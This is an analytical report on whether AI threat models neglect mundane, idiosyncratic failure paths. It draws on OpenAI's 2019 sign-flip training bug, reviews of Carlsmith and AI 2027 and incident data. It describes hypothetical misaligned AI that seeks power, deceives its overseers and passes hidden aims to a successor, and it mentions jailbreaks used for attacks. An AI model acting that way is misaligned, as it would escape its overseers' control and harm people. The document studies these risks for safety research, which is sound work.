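# Do AI threat models underweight mundane and idiosyncratic failure paths?

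## What the question means, shown by one incident

A threat model describes who or what could cause a given harm, the steps involved, and the safeguards they would have to get past. Researchers, companies and legislators write threat models for catastrophes involving AI. Most of these rest on one strong mechanism, such as an AI system that schemes against its developers or an attacker who uses a capable model to build a weapon. Failures in ordinary software tend to start in more mundane ways. Somebody changes a setting or ships an update without testing it, and the damage depends on what other conditions happen to hold that day. Whether AI threat models give such beginnings too little weight is several questions, which an accident at OpenAI in 2019 helps to separate.

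### A sign error at OpenAI

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) described training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Paid raters judged sample continuations, and the researchers used these judgements to train a second network, the reward model. Given a passage and a continuation, the reward model outputs a number, called the reward, that predicts how much the raters would like the continuation. The researchers then adjusted GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which outputs that receive higher rewards become more likely.

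Reward alone ruins the text. With nothing to hold it back, the model drifts towards strings of words that score well and mean nothing (one sample contained "easily easily easily"). So the researchers subtracted a penalty for straying from the original GPT-2, and trained on the difference:

$$R = r - \beta \log(\pi/\rho)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for a continuation of a given passage, $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives that continuation, and $\rho$ is the probability that the original GPT-2 gives it. $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for the difference between $\pi$ and $\rho$. A continuation loses points if the model in training gives it a much higher probability than the original GPT-2 does. This is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

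Then someone refactored the code, which means tidying its structure without intending to change what it does, and introduced a bug. Ziegler and colleagues report that it flipped the sign of the reward, which would usually produce incoherent text, but that it flipped the sign of the KL penalty as well. Set against the formula, this is a little puzzling. If each term had changed sign exactly once, training would have maximised $-r + \beta \log(\pi/\rho)$, which pays the model for leaving English behind. What came out was fluent text with the preferences reversed, and that requires

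$$R' = -r - \beta \log(\pi/\rho)$$

with the penalty the right way round. Probably the mistake entered the calculation twice, once inside the penalty and once over the whole sum, so that the penalty flipped and flipped back while the raters' part flipped once. The pseudonymous Writer, in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script, gives this reconstruction and calls it no more than plausible, since OpenAI never published the exact details.

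If training fully optimized the intended objective, the model would produce each continuation with probability proportional to $\rho\,e^{r/\beta}$. The faulty objective makes the exponent negative, so the model would still write the kind of text GPT-2 might have written, but it would favor whatever the raters liked least.

The researchers' published instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even where its attitude was positive. The reward model therefore gave explicit text its lowest scores, which the bug turned into the highest. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the passage. Without that instruction, the same bug would presumably have produced gloomy prose. The account of the bug mentions "very low ratings", which suggests that the run dates from an earlier version of the project, when raters gave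 marks from 1 to 10 instead of picking the best of four.

The researchers were asleep during the run, so nobody stopped it, and they discovered the problem only after it had finished. The raters may well have known sooner. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) says that in runs that gathered ratings during training, a sample's rating usually came back about thirty minutes after the sample was generated. If this was such a run, people were looking at the output within the hour. They could rate it low, but each low rating would only have made the reward model better at identifying the kind of text the training was moving towards. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker halt the production line, would have allowed any rater to stop the training.

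The harm was one spoiled training run. The model produced lewd fiction, which Ziegler and colleagues call "maximally bad output". It was maximally bad only by the standard of the raters' instructions, and far worse outcomes are possible.

### Faults, paths and safeguards

Engineers who study reliable computing have standard terms for the parts of such an incident. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call the cause a fault and the wrong internal state it produces an error. A failure occurs when the service users receive departs from correct service, and many errors never cause one. A fault that has not yet caused an error is called dormant or, more commonly, latent. The event that turns it into a failure is the trigger. At OpenAI, the reversed sign was latent from when the code changed until someone started a training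 run. The lack of a stop button was also a latent fault, and probably an older one. It did no harm in runs that went well, and mattered only when the reversed sign made a run go wrong.

A safeguard is anything, technical or human, meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm. The 2019 run had several. The KL penalty worked as intended, which is why the output was readable obscenity instead of harmless noise. The instruction against explicit text ended up describing what the model was trained to produce. The raters could see the problem but had no way to act on it, and the researchers who could have acted were asleep.

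The reversed sign is a mundane fault, an ordinary error like a wrong setting, a missed alert or a careless permission. In the forum debate *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one participant mentions having made this mistake many times, after which the AI system simply failed to learn. Normally the programmer then finds the error and starts again. A failure path is a chain of events from a first fault to a harm. The path at OpenAI was idiosyncratic, meaning that it depended on details peculiar to one system at one time: the bug had to leave the penalty intact, the raters had to have that instruction, and the run had to continue overnight. So a mundane fault, even a very common one, can lead to harm by a rare, idiosyncratic path.

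A stylised path is the same kind of story reduced to one general mechanism, without the local detail. Here, the mechanism is a sign error that turns an AI's goal into its opposite. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) described this path before the accident, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, pointing out that an AI built to maximise human values $V$ is only a small change away from one that maximises $-V$, and imagining a cosmic ray flipping the sign. Yudkowsky advised keeping detailed descriptions of the worst outcomes out of early systems. People labelling examples could give death and anything worse than death the same "bad" label, so that an AI with a reversed goal would have nothing specific to aim at. OpenAI's instruction did the opposite on a small scale, by singling out one category as the worst. Someone who had read Yudkowsky in 2019 would have known the mechanism and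 roughly the right precaution, but nothing about refactors, double sign changes or unattended runs.

### Three claims in one

The threat models of the day covered the 2019 path under the general category "sign error", but they did not list the actual sequence of events. No list of scenarios can include every detail. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) observes that in nuclear engineering, a scenario such as "pipe break" is really a category that covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. A fair test of a threat model is whether it has a category that would have led someone to the right safeguard.

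People who complain that AI threat models underweight mundane and idiosyncratic paths may have any of these claims in mind:

1. The paths are missing from the models.
2. The models list them but give them too little probability.
3. They get too little preventive effort.

*Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* records a debate over whether the OpenAI bug makes an outcome worse than human extinction a serious possibility. None of the participants had overlooked this failure path, but their estimates of its probability differed by orders of magnitude. One started at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, and lowered that estimate tenfold during the discussion. Another expected the bug to happen again, but saw less than a one in a million chance that a system trained from scratch on the reversed goal would kill everyone before anyone noticed. This participant reasoned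 that training takes time and people would switch the system off. The discussion also included the argument that a reversed goal is dangerous only if nearly everything else about the system works.

A worried participant replied that the people in charge might be negligent, or that some coincidence might keep them from noticing. The 2019 run partly supports both sides. The error was obvious early in training, as the sceptics would expect, but the run still continued to the end.

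The participants also disagreed about whether prevention was worth the effort, and agreeing on the probability would not have settled this. One thought that an extra hour or so of reading the code would have caught the bug, so prevention was worthwhile even if the risk was very small. Another replied that lecturing machine-learning researchers about sign errors would mostly persuade them that worries about AI are crazy, and that this harm would outweigh the benefit even if the risk were 1 in 30,000.

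One of these claims can also be true without the others in other cases. Programmers catch sign errors by testing and by reading one another's code, though nobody describes this as preventing a catastrophe, so a path can get plenty of attention even if no threat model includes it. A button that stops a training run works even when nobody listed the cause of the problem. And a threat model can have the probability of a path about right while its developer neglects an easy repair. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), a post whose first example is the OpenAI bug, mainly argues that AI safety researchers put too little effort into exploring how people might fail in foolish ways. The forum's sceptics doubt that such failures would escalate far.

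### What counts as a catastrophe

Definitions of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of millions in the number of people affected. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property. New York has since adopted the same thresholds (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), and a draft federal bill from the AI company Anthropic also uses them (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allow recovery. It classes risks as existential if humanity could never recover its full potential.

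The California law also restricts how the harm must come about. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a harm counts only if the model does one of three things: it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. Suppose that a wrong setting in an AI system that schedules hospital treatment kills sixty patients. On a plain reading, none of the three applies, so the deaths fall outside the definition. That may be sensible for a law aimed at particular dangers, but using the same definition here would decide part of the answer in advance by excluding a mundane failure.

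In the rest of this report, a catastrophe is a single incident in which an AI system materially contributes, by any mechanism, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A mundane fault could meet this threshold without coming close to causing human extinction, so arguments about extinction need separate evidence.

### Listed paths, unlisted paths and the share of incidents

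Kaplan and Garrick define risk as a set of triplets: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. They were partly answering a critic of reactor safety studies whose worry was the scenarios that nobody had thought of. Their reply was to add one more entry to the list, an "other" category for everything not already on it. For catastrophe as defined above, the total probability over some period is then

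$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i + u$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of a catastrophe by listed path $i$, and $u$ is the probability of one by any of the unlisted paths taken together. The categories must not overlap, or the sum counts some events twice. A threat model that stops at the $N$th path and offers its total as the whole risk has set $u$ to zero, whether or not its writers believe that.

Kaplan and Garrick point to one piece of evidence about the size of $u$ that is always available: the unlisted scenarios have not happened yet, or they would be on the list. That is weak reassurance for AI systems with serious responsibilities, which have existed for only a short time. The existence of unlisted paths also cannot by itself favour one course of action over another, because every course has them, including the decision not to build something. Mundane failure is not the same as $u$, which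 includes exotic mechanisms that nobody has thought of and excludes the many mundane faults already on somebody's list.

Even if most AI incidents start with ordinary mistakes, most of the catastrophic risk may not, because incidents differ in how likely they are to grow. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 incidents begin with a mundane fault, and each of these has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a catastrophe. The other 50 begin with an attacker or a scheming system, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance. The expected number of catastrophes is then 0.00095 from the mundane group and 0.005 from the rest. Mundane faults therefore account for about 16% of the expected catastrophes, even though they start 95% of the incidents.

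The same arithmetic favours the other side if the mundane chance is raised to one in 100,000. That is still only a tenth of the figure for attackers and schemers, but the mundane share of the risk rises to about two-thirds. With 19 mundane incidents for every other one, the two risks are equal when the mundane chance is one-nineteenth of the other. An incident count can therefore be used to work out how dangerous the average mundane fault would have to be, relative to the alternatives, for mundane faults to dominate, but not whether they are that dangerous. That depends on how often a small mistake gets past every safeguard in its way. A coding error, unlike an attacker, does not look for a way around a safeguard, which makes this less likely, but the error can be in the safeguard itself, which makes it more likely.

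## What published AI threat models and risk lists include

The claim that AI threat models omit mundane and idiosyncratic paths is the easiest of the three to check, because many of the models are public. This section covers nine that people in AI safety and policy often cite, a reasonable sample but not a random one: Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, DeepMind's 2022 review of threat models, Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like", a 2023 overview of catastrophic risks by Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues, the scenario *AI 2027*, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the International AI Safety Report 2026. The questions for each are what starts the path, who acts, whether an ordinary error is a named cause, how competent the defenders are assumed to be, and whether the document gives a probability to paths it doesn't list.

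### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2022 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is the most explicit of the nine about probability. Carlsmith asked how likely it was that, by 2070, AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity. The report splits this outcome into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

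| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
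| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and later raised the estimate to above 10%.

The path starts with a system whose objectives are wrong, and the system itself is the main actor. None of the premises mentions an ordinary error. But missed alerts and careless permissions partly determine whether power-seeking grows from a trillion dollars of damage to the loss of human control, and anyone who puts 40% on that step has presumably allowed for some of them. So the product of the probabilities includes mundane faults that help a power-seeking system, but not those that do harm with no such system involved.

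Those paths fall in the other 95% of the probability, where at least one premise fails. The third premise is the first to fail with probability $0.52 \times 0.60 = 0.312$. In that branch, people have the technology and want to use it, and building a safe version is not much harder than building a dangerous one. A mistake like OpenAI's reversed sign belongs here because the method works and somebody applies it wrongly. If such mistakes had a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within the branch, they would add 0.3 percentage points to Carlsmith's 5.1%. To match the 5.1%, the chance would have to be about 16%, which looks far too high for mistakes on a problem that engineers otherwise know how to solve.

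A slip that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage is much easier to imagine. But the power-seeking figure to compare it with also rises, to at least the 13.5% after the fourth premise, since a trillion dollars of damage is far above that threshold.

Carlsmith reasonably left these paths out, because the report was about power-seeking. A reader who took its 5% estimate as the total risk from AI would be mistakenly setting $u$, the term for unlisted paths, to zero.

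### The objection to multiplying

The forum post *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* argues that forecasters who break a failure story into a conjunction of claims risk missing important dangers, and gives Carlsmith's report as an example of this approach. In one of the post's scenarios, someone gets past the restrictions on a model and uses its scientific knowledge for a terrorist attack, which requires no AI system with aims of its own. In another, a model that imitates people well imitates an angry person and does something far worse than the harmless outbursts everyone has grown used to. In a third, companies and governments hand control to systems that look fine in normal conditions, and no deception is involved. All three scenarios can end badly even if one of Carlsmith's premises is false.

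The post ranks its scenarios by how embarrassing it would be to fail to prevent them, which is a half-serious way of making a serious point about competence. Analysts who weigh up each actor's incentives tend to assume that an obvious danger will be dealt with. But if one person's mistake is enough for a catastrophe, what matters is whether the danger is obvious to everybody in a position to make the mistake. Suppose that 200 people are in that position and each has a 1% chance of overlooking it. If they err independently, the chance that at least one does is

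$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

The arithmetic holds only if one mistake is enough to cause a failure. Even in OpenAI's spoiled training run, the coding error alone was not enough. Safeguards are meant to ensure that a failure takes more than one mistake. If they work independently, the chance that all of them fail drops quickly as more are added.

The objection is also narrower than it first seems, because multiplying premises is a good way to estimate the probability of a single path. A missing path can be estimated too and added to the total, as Kaplan and Garrick's sum requires. The post does not do this either. It describes its scenarios as neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive and gives them no probabilities, so its list, like Carlsmith's, has no figure for $u$.

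### Scenarios and the competence of their defenders

DeepMind's 2022 review, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, sorted published threat models by the technical cause of the misalignment and the route from there to catastrophe. The causes were specification gaming, in which training feedback rewards the wrong behaviour, and goal misgeneralisation, in which the feedback is correct but the system pursues something else once conditions change. The routes were power-seeking by a misaligned system and harmful interaction among many systems. OpenAI's sign error would count as specification gaming, since training rewarded the wrong behaviour. But the category probably wouldn't have led anyone to the right safeguard, because researchers who worry about specification gaming look for flaws in the objective they have chosen, and OpenAI's objective was sound until a code cleanup flipped its sign.

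*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a single path in much more detail. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains a series of AI systems to speed up its own research. Most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks, and only a small part aims at honesty. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process cannot distinguish honest claims from claims that merely look honest. By September 2027, the company's newest system, Agent-4, has aims that differ from its written specification, and it plans to give its successor the same aims. The failure comes from the limits of what the training can measure rather than from a slip such as a typing error, so the path is stylised despite its many specific details.

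AI 2027 includes some mundane faults, but they are peripheral. Early in the story, OpenBrain's security is typical of a fast-growing company with 3,000 staff. The company shuts down most of its data centres' outside connections only after China steals a model called Agent-2, although this quick fix makes another theft far slower with little loss of progress. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain defines deployment as external release, so the institute does not hear about the models that matter. Of the 200 OpenBrain researchers who know what Agent-2 can do, 10 work on alignment. Reliability engineers would call these latent faults. They speed up the race and weaken the response, but the misalignment would have arisen without them.

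The way Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario helps explain this. They started from the present, asked repeatedly what would happen next, and threw out drafts until they had a story they found plausible. A writer who picks a plausible next event every time will rarely pick a freak coincidence. Yet if each of 20 steps in a history independently has a 90% chance of going roughly as expected, the chance that all 20 do is about 12%. A scenario without odd events can therefore be a good guide to each step and still be unlike almost any real history. Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of their work guesswork and do not offer it as a complete list of dangers.

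*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* criticises *AI 2027* and other well-known takeover stories for featuring fairly competent defenders. It suggests that the stories do this because they seem designed to persuade sceptics who expect people to act sensibly. This is a sound way to argue that a takeover is possible, since an AI system that could beat a good defence could also beat a poor one, but it is a poor guide to where most of the risk lies. A weaker system facing a negligent defence may be the more likely combination, and writers who want to convince sceptics have little reason to describe it.

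The complaint is partly unfair to *AI 2027*. A comment under the post reports Kokotajlo's view that the scenario does not depict a competent US government. The story supports this, since its President takes the advice of technology executives on whether to nationalise OpenBrain, and officials treat a rogue AI as an unlikely contingency for a small group to plan for. OpenBrain also sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety, in case they leak. Another participant in the discussion answered that many scenarios assume incompetence, "just not enough of it". A later scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it deliberately assumes the government does what the scenario's writers recommend.

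However, participants in the debate about defenders tend to conflate incompetence with mundane faults. The low-competence post's list of neglected scenarios includes a ministry ordering a laboratory to switch off its safety filters, and a company refusing an alignment technique because it raises costs by 2%. These are deliberate decisions, whereas leaving a test account open or reversing a sign is an accident. A threat model could therefore describe foolish governments at length and still omit every path that starts with a wrong setting.

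### Threat models that include ordinary failure

The low-competence post names Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019) and Andrew Critch's essay on multipolar failure as partial exceptions to its complaint. In Critch's essay, competing automated companies gradually use up what humans need. In the first half of Christiano's essay, institutions use AI to pursue what they can measure, and human judgement slowly loses its influence without any single villain or dramatic mistake. In the second half, AI systems that seek influence spread through the economy, and the breakdown comes at a moment of weakness such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when automated systems fail in a cascade.

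This is a latent fault that almost anything could trigger. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* describes a similar collapse and explains why oversight might fail during it. The shock might break the monitoring equipment, distract the people in charge, or exceed a capacity limit that was ample on a normal day. A capacity limit that nobody tested under load is a very mundane fault. Both accounts name the kind of fault, but neither traces a particular path or gives a probability.

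In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside go further by making "organizational risks" one of their four main categories, beside malicious use, competitive races and rogue AI. The category covers accidents in organisations that face no attacker and little competitive pressure. In one example, a company accidentally puts a critical bug into an AI system meant to improve its services, and they cite the 2019 sign error as a precedent. Another example is the accidental release of a dangerous system, which is hard to reverse because anyone can copy the files. They argue that accidents are bound to happen in complex systems, so organisations should concentrate on keeping them from becoming catastrophes.

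The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired on behalf of about 30 governments, also includes ordinary failure, treating unreliable systems separately from loss of control among the risks from malfunctions. Two of the most widely read documents in the field therefore cover ordinary error, so the simplest version of the complaint, that AI threat models ignore it, is false. However, the documents that include this category do not estimate how often an accident in it would grow into a catastrophe, and Carlsmith, the only one of the nine to multiply probabilities into a total, leaves the category out.

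### What company frameworks are for

AI companies' safety frameworks begin with what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability matters to the framework only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The April 2025 version is still in use. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach in May, when it published a separate framework for legal compliance. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI applied the *Preparedness Framework* to a model called Astra in August and concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

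A wrong setting can never pass these tests because it is not a capability. Excluding it makes some sense, since a company needs a rule for when a more powerful model requires stronger safeguards, and a list of possible typing errors would not help to write one. Ordinary error matters at the next stage, when people have to build and run those safeguards. A commentary on the 2025 revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the new attention to misalignment in models that the company uses internally, but criticizes the parts on safeguards for generally setting no level of assurance. If a company does not state how reliable a safeguard has to be, nobody can judge whether a one-in-a-thousand configuration error is acceptable.

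The longest section of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 8, 2026) is about risk reports. Its headings cover the reports' scope and contents, what the company may redact, and how external reviewers are chosen and given access. None is specifically for operational mistakes. This is weak evidence of neglect, because a risk report can discuss a mistake under any heading, and an outside reviewer is well placed to ask about one. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, also uses thresholds of dangerous capability.

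In all three frameworks, the threat usually comes from a malicious user or a misaligned model, and the company is the defender. The company wrote the framework as its own plan, and naturally assumed that it would carry the plan out.

### Risk lists beside recorded incidents

*The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, tests whether developers and researchers worry about the right things by comparing the risks they list with harms that have occurred. For developers, it uses about 461,000 model cards, the descriptions that people attach to AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. For researchers, it uses the MIT AI Risk Repository, which holds 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. The harms come from 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a collection of news reports about harm involving AI.

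Most developers wrote nothing about risks. Only 64,116 cards had a section on them, and about 85% of those sections were unfilled templates or pointers to another card. The remaining 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, which Rao and colleagues reduced to 2,863 distinct risks. They used the language model GPT-4o to sort the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven categories, running it three times on each item and keeping the answers that came up at least twice.

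| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus system failures and limitations | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

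Developers do not appear to underweight mundane failures. System failures and limitations make up 37% of the risks they mention, compared with 24% of incidents. Many of the entries are mundane, such as texts longer than 128 tokens or a misclassification caused by the way the software splits up words. AI systems that pursue their own goals account for less than 1% of both developers' risks and recorded harms. Rao and colleagues found that both groups underrate fraud, manipulation and misinformation, where people use working systems to deceive others.

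The shares for developers count every mention, including duplicates, and 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of another card's, so the shares measure which warnings people paste as much as which dangers they think about. The finding about researchers and malicious use is also less certain than it looks, because human coders sorted the repository's risks and GPT-4o sorted the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository, it agreed with the human coders 83% of the time. Its most common error, made on 32 of the 967 risks (3.3%), was to choose malicious use when the humans had chosen another category. An error of that size among the incidents could explain much of the five-point gap between 17% and 22%.

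The bigger problem for this question is that the categories mostly describe kinds of harm. If a wrong setting exposes medical records, the case is filed under privacy, as a deliberate leak would be. So although the comparison shows that developers document many technical limitations, it can't show how many recorded harms began with a mundane fault.

Two other studies coded causes more directly. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covered 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video, drawn from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection. Two of the researchers read the incidents and recorded the failure or failures that contributed most directly to each harm. Problems in how people used the system came up 301 times, against 118 for development and testing, 112 for design and 9 for release. Malicious use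 accounted for 198 of the 301 and played a part in about 40% of the incidents. Fabricated information from a model came up 56 times, and failed safety guardrails only 13 times.

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hoffmann (2025) found nearly the opposite in a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The most common mechanism of harm was AI failure (an error, malfunction or bias in the system), which contributed to 89 incidents. Most incidents involved unintentional harm. Besides AI failures, this includes failures of human oversight and what Hoffmann calls integration harm, where the system works but its use still hurts people. For example, Chicago's gunshot detectors sent police out so often that officers took longer to reach emergency callers.

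Much of the disagreement comes from the samples. Li and colleagues looked only at generative AI, which is well suited to making fake videos of politicians, while Hoffmann's sample also includes robots, scheduling software and search engines. Hoffmann also coded harm in borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence of intent, which raises the unintentional share. In 48 cases it was unclear whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built one to do harm, but this does not affect the count of AI failures.

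Neither study separates mundane faults from other failures. "AI failure" covers both a model that was never good enough for its job and a good one that somebody configured badly. Hoffmann attributes the 89 cases to people deploying systems for tasks the systems cannot yet do reliably. Li and colleagues note that public reports did not let them examine a system's components or control actions, where a wrong setting would appear. Recording the most direct cause can also hide mundane faults behind malicious use. If a fraudster with a cloned voice talks a company into a transfer because nobody enforced the rule requiring a second signature, the case counts as malicious use, and the unenforced rule may not appear in the data.

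The studies do support including combinations of failures in a threat model, because some harms need two failures together. For an incident in which lawyers submitted invented cases to a court, Li and colleagues recorded both the model's fabrication and the users' failure to check it, and judged that the harm required both. A list that treats each risk separately leaves out such combinations. Hoffmann points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for developers to model the pathways by which a risk could materialise, and suggests starting with the report's six mechanisms.

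### Reporting bias and rare large harms

All these counts depend on what journalists choose to cover. Suppose that in one year mundane faults start 900 harmful incidents and malicious users start 100, and that the press reports 2% of the mundane incidents and 20% of the malicious ones. A database built from news stories would then contain 18 mundane incidents and 20 malicious ones. Malicious users would account for 53% of the recorded incidents but only 10% of the actual ones. Correcting this reporting bias requires an independent estimate of the reporting rates.

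The bias probably supports the view that mundane faults are underweighted. Li and colleagues expect databases to contain too many deepfakes, which are sensational and easy to understand, and too few problems with data handling or safety guardrails, because companies have little reason to publicise what they find in their own testing. Hoffmann likewise suspects that the database underrepresents unspectacular harms. It also leaves out harms that build up gradually, since an incident has to be a distinct event. The size of these gaps is unknown. Some mundane failures may even be overreported, because an AI system's ridiculous mistakes also make good news stories.

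Even with better reporting, incident records would contain very little information about events that kill more than 50 people, because they mostly describe fraud, defamation and embarrassment. Li and colleagues coded the harms in 499 incidents, assuming the worst case where the outcome was unclear, and classified 5 harms as loss of life and 2 as bodily injury.

If a database holds 500 independent incidents and none became a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of an incident becoming one is below about 0.6%, the value of $p$ at which $(1-p)^{500} = 0.05$. The two chances compared earlier for mundane incidents, one in a million and one in 100,000, gave opposite answers about where most of the risk lies. Both are at least hundreds of times below this limit, so the database fits them almost equally well. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take around 300,000 incidents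 without a catastrophe, and by then the systems that produced the early incidents would be long out of use.

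## What causes software outages and security breaches

AI incident databases rarely show whether a harm began with a wrong setting. Records of ordinary software failures often do, because the engineers who repair a system usually write down what broke it. Researchers have read hundreds of these write-ups and counted the causes. AI systems run on the same kinds of servers, networks and databases, so the counts are a good guide to how AI services stop working, though a weaker guide to what an AI system might do while running normally.

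### Causes of cloud outages

*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) covers 597 unplanned outages from 2009 to 2015 at 32 popular internet services, including Gmail, Facebook, Netflix and Amazon's cloud. The researchers found public reports of the outages by searching the web for each service, month by month. At least four of them reviewed each outage, and they tagged it with every cause the reports named. The reports named no cause for 355 outages, leaving 242 with at least one named cause.

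| Cause | Outages | Share of the 242 |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades | 54 | 22% |
| Network failures | 52 | 21% |
| Software bugs | 51 | 21% |
| Wrong settings | 34 | 14% |
| Too much traffic | 31 | 13% |
| Failure of another company's or team's service | 28 | 12% |
| Power failures | 21 | 9% |
| Security attacks | 17 | 7% |
| Human error | 14 | 6% |

Four smaller categories (storage, servers, natural disasters and unspecified hardware) each account for 13 or fewer outages. The shares total more than 100% because an outage can have several tags. Gunawi and colleagues give lower percentages, such as 16% for upgrades, because they divide by the number of tags instead of outages.

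Mundane faults easily outnumber attacks here, but a count of outages will miss most attackers, because a thief who wants data will try to keep the service running. Human error also looks surprisingly rare, but the researchers used that tag only when a report specifically described a person's mistake. When a report lists the cause as "a configuration problem," readers can't tell whether a person or a program got the configuration wrong.

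Many of the outages happened only because several faults combined. In 2014, an operator upgrading Microsoft's Azure cloud switched on a new setting for the servers that handle "blob" storage. Engineers had tested the setting only on the servers that handle "table" storage. The setting exposed a bug in the blob servers, and the service went down. The causes of that outage include an upgrade, a wrong setting, a human error and a bug.

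All of these companies had spare equipment, but Gunawi and colleagues found that it often failed to take over because nothing detected the original failure, the code for switching over had a bug, or the backup failed too. Backups tended to run the same software as the equipment they backed up. In one case the main and reserve network devices had the same memory bug, and in another, expiring security certificates cut off many storage servers at once. This is common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards that people had assumed were independent.

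Recovery can also make an outage worse. When some of Amazon's storage machines lost contact with the copies of their data in 2011, they all began searching for space to make new ones, and the extra traffic overloaded the machines that still worked.

### How small errors become large outages

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 serious failures, randomly sampled from the bug trackers of five widely used systems that store and process data across many machines. The researchers read the discussions, logs and patches for each failure and reproduced 73 of them. They classed 48 of the 198 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost data or normal access.

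In 44 of those 48 catastrophic failures (92%), the software detected a non-fatal error, but the code for handling it made things worse. Only 25% of the other failures involved faulty error handling. These figures imply that faulty error handling played a part in about 82 of the 198 failures. Of those 82, 54% were catastrophic, compared with 3% of the remaining 116 or so.

Some of the faulty code was careless. In about a third of the catastrophic failures, the error handler did nothing or only logged the error, shut down the whole cluster in response to almost any error, or contained a note such as "TODO" in place of the code to handle the error. One of these unfinished handlers took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. Other failures were much harder to foresee. In one, a single user's computer had faulty memory, so nearly every block of data it read looked corrupt, and it reported this to the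 central server. The server marked each copy as permanently damaged without checking, and everyone lost access to good data.

The paths to failure were often idiosyncratic. More than three-quarters of the failures required at least two events, and in 88% of those the order of events mattered. Nobody could have listed all the sequences in advance. Yet Yuan and colleagues found that 77% of the failures could be reproduced with a small automated test, and 98% needed no more than three machines. They recommend starting from the error handlers and working backwards to find tests that would trigger them. This would help a developer find many of the dangerous spots without imagining how the system might reach them.

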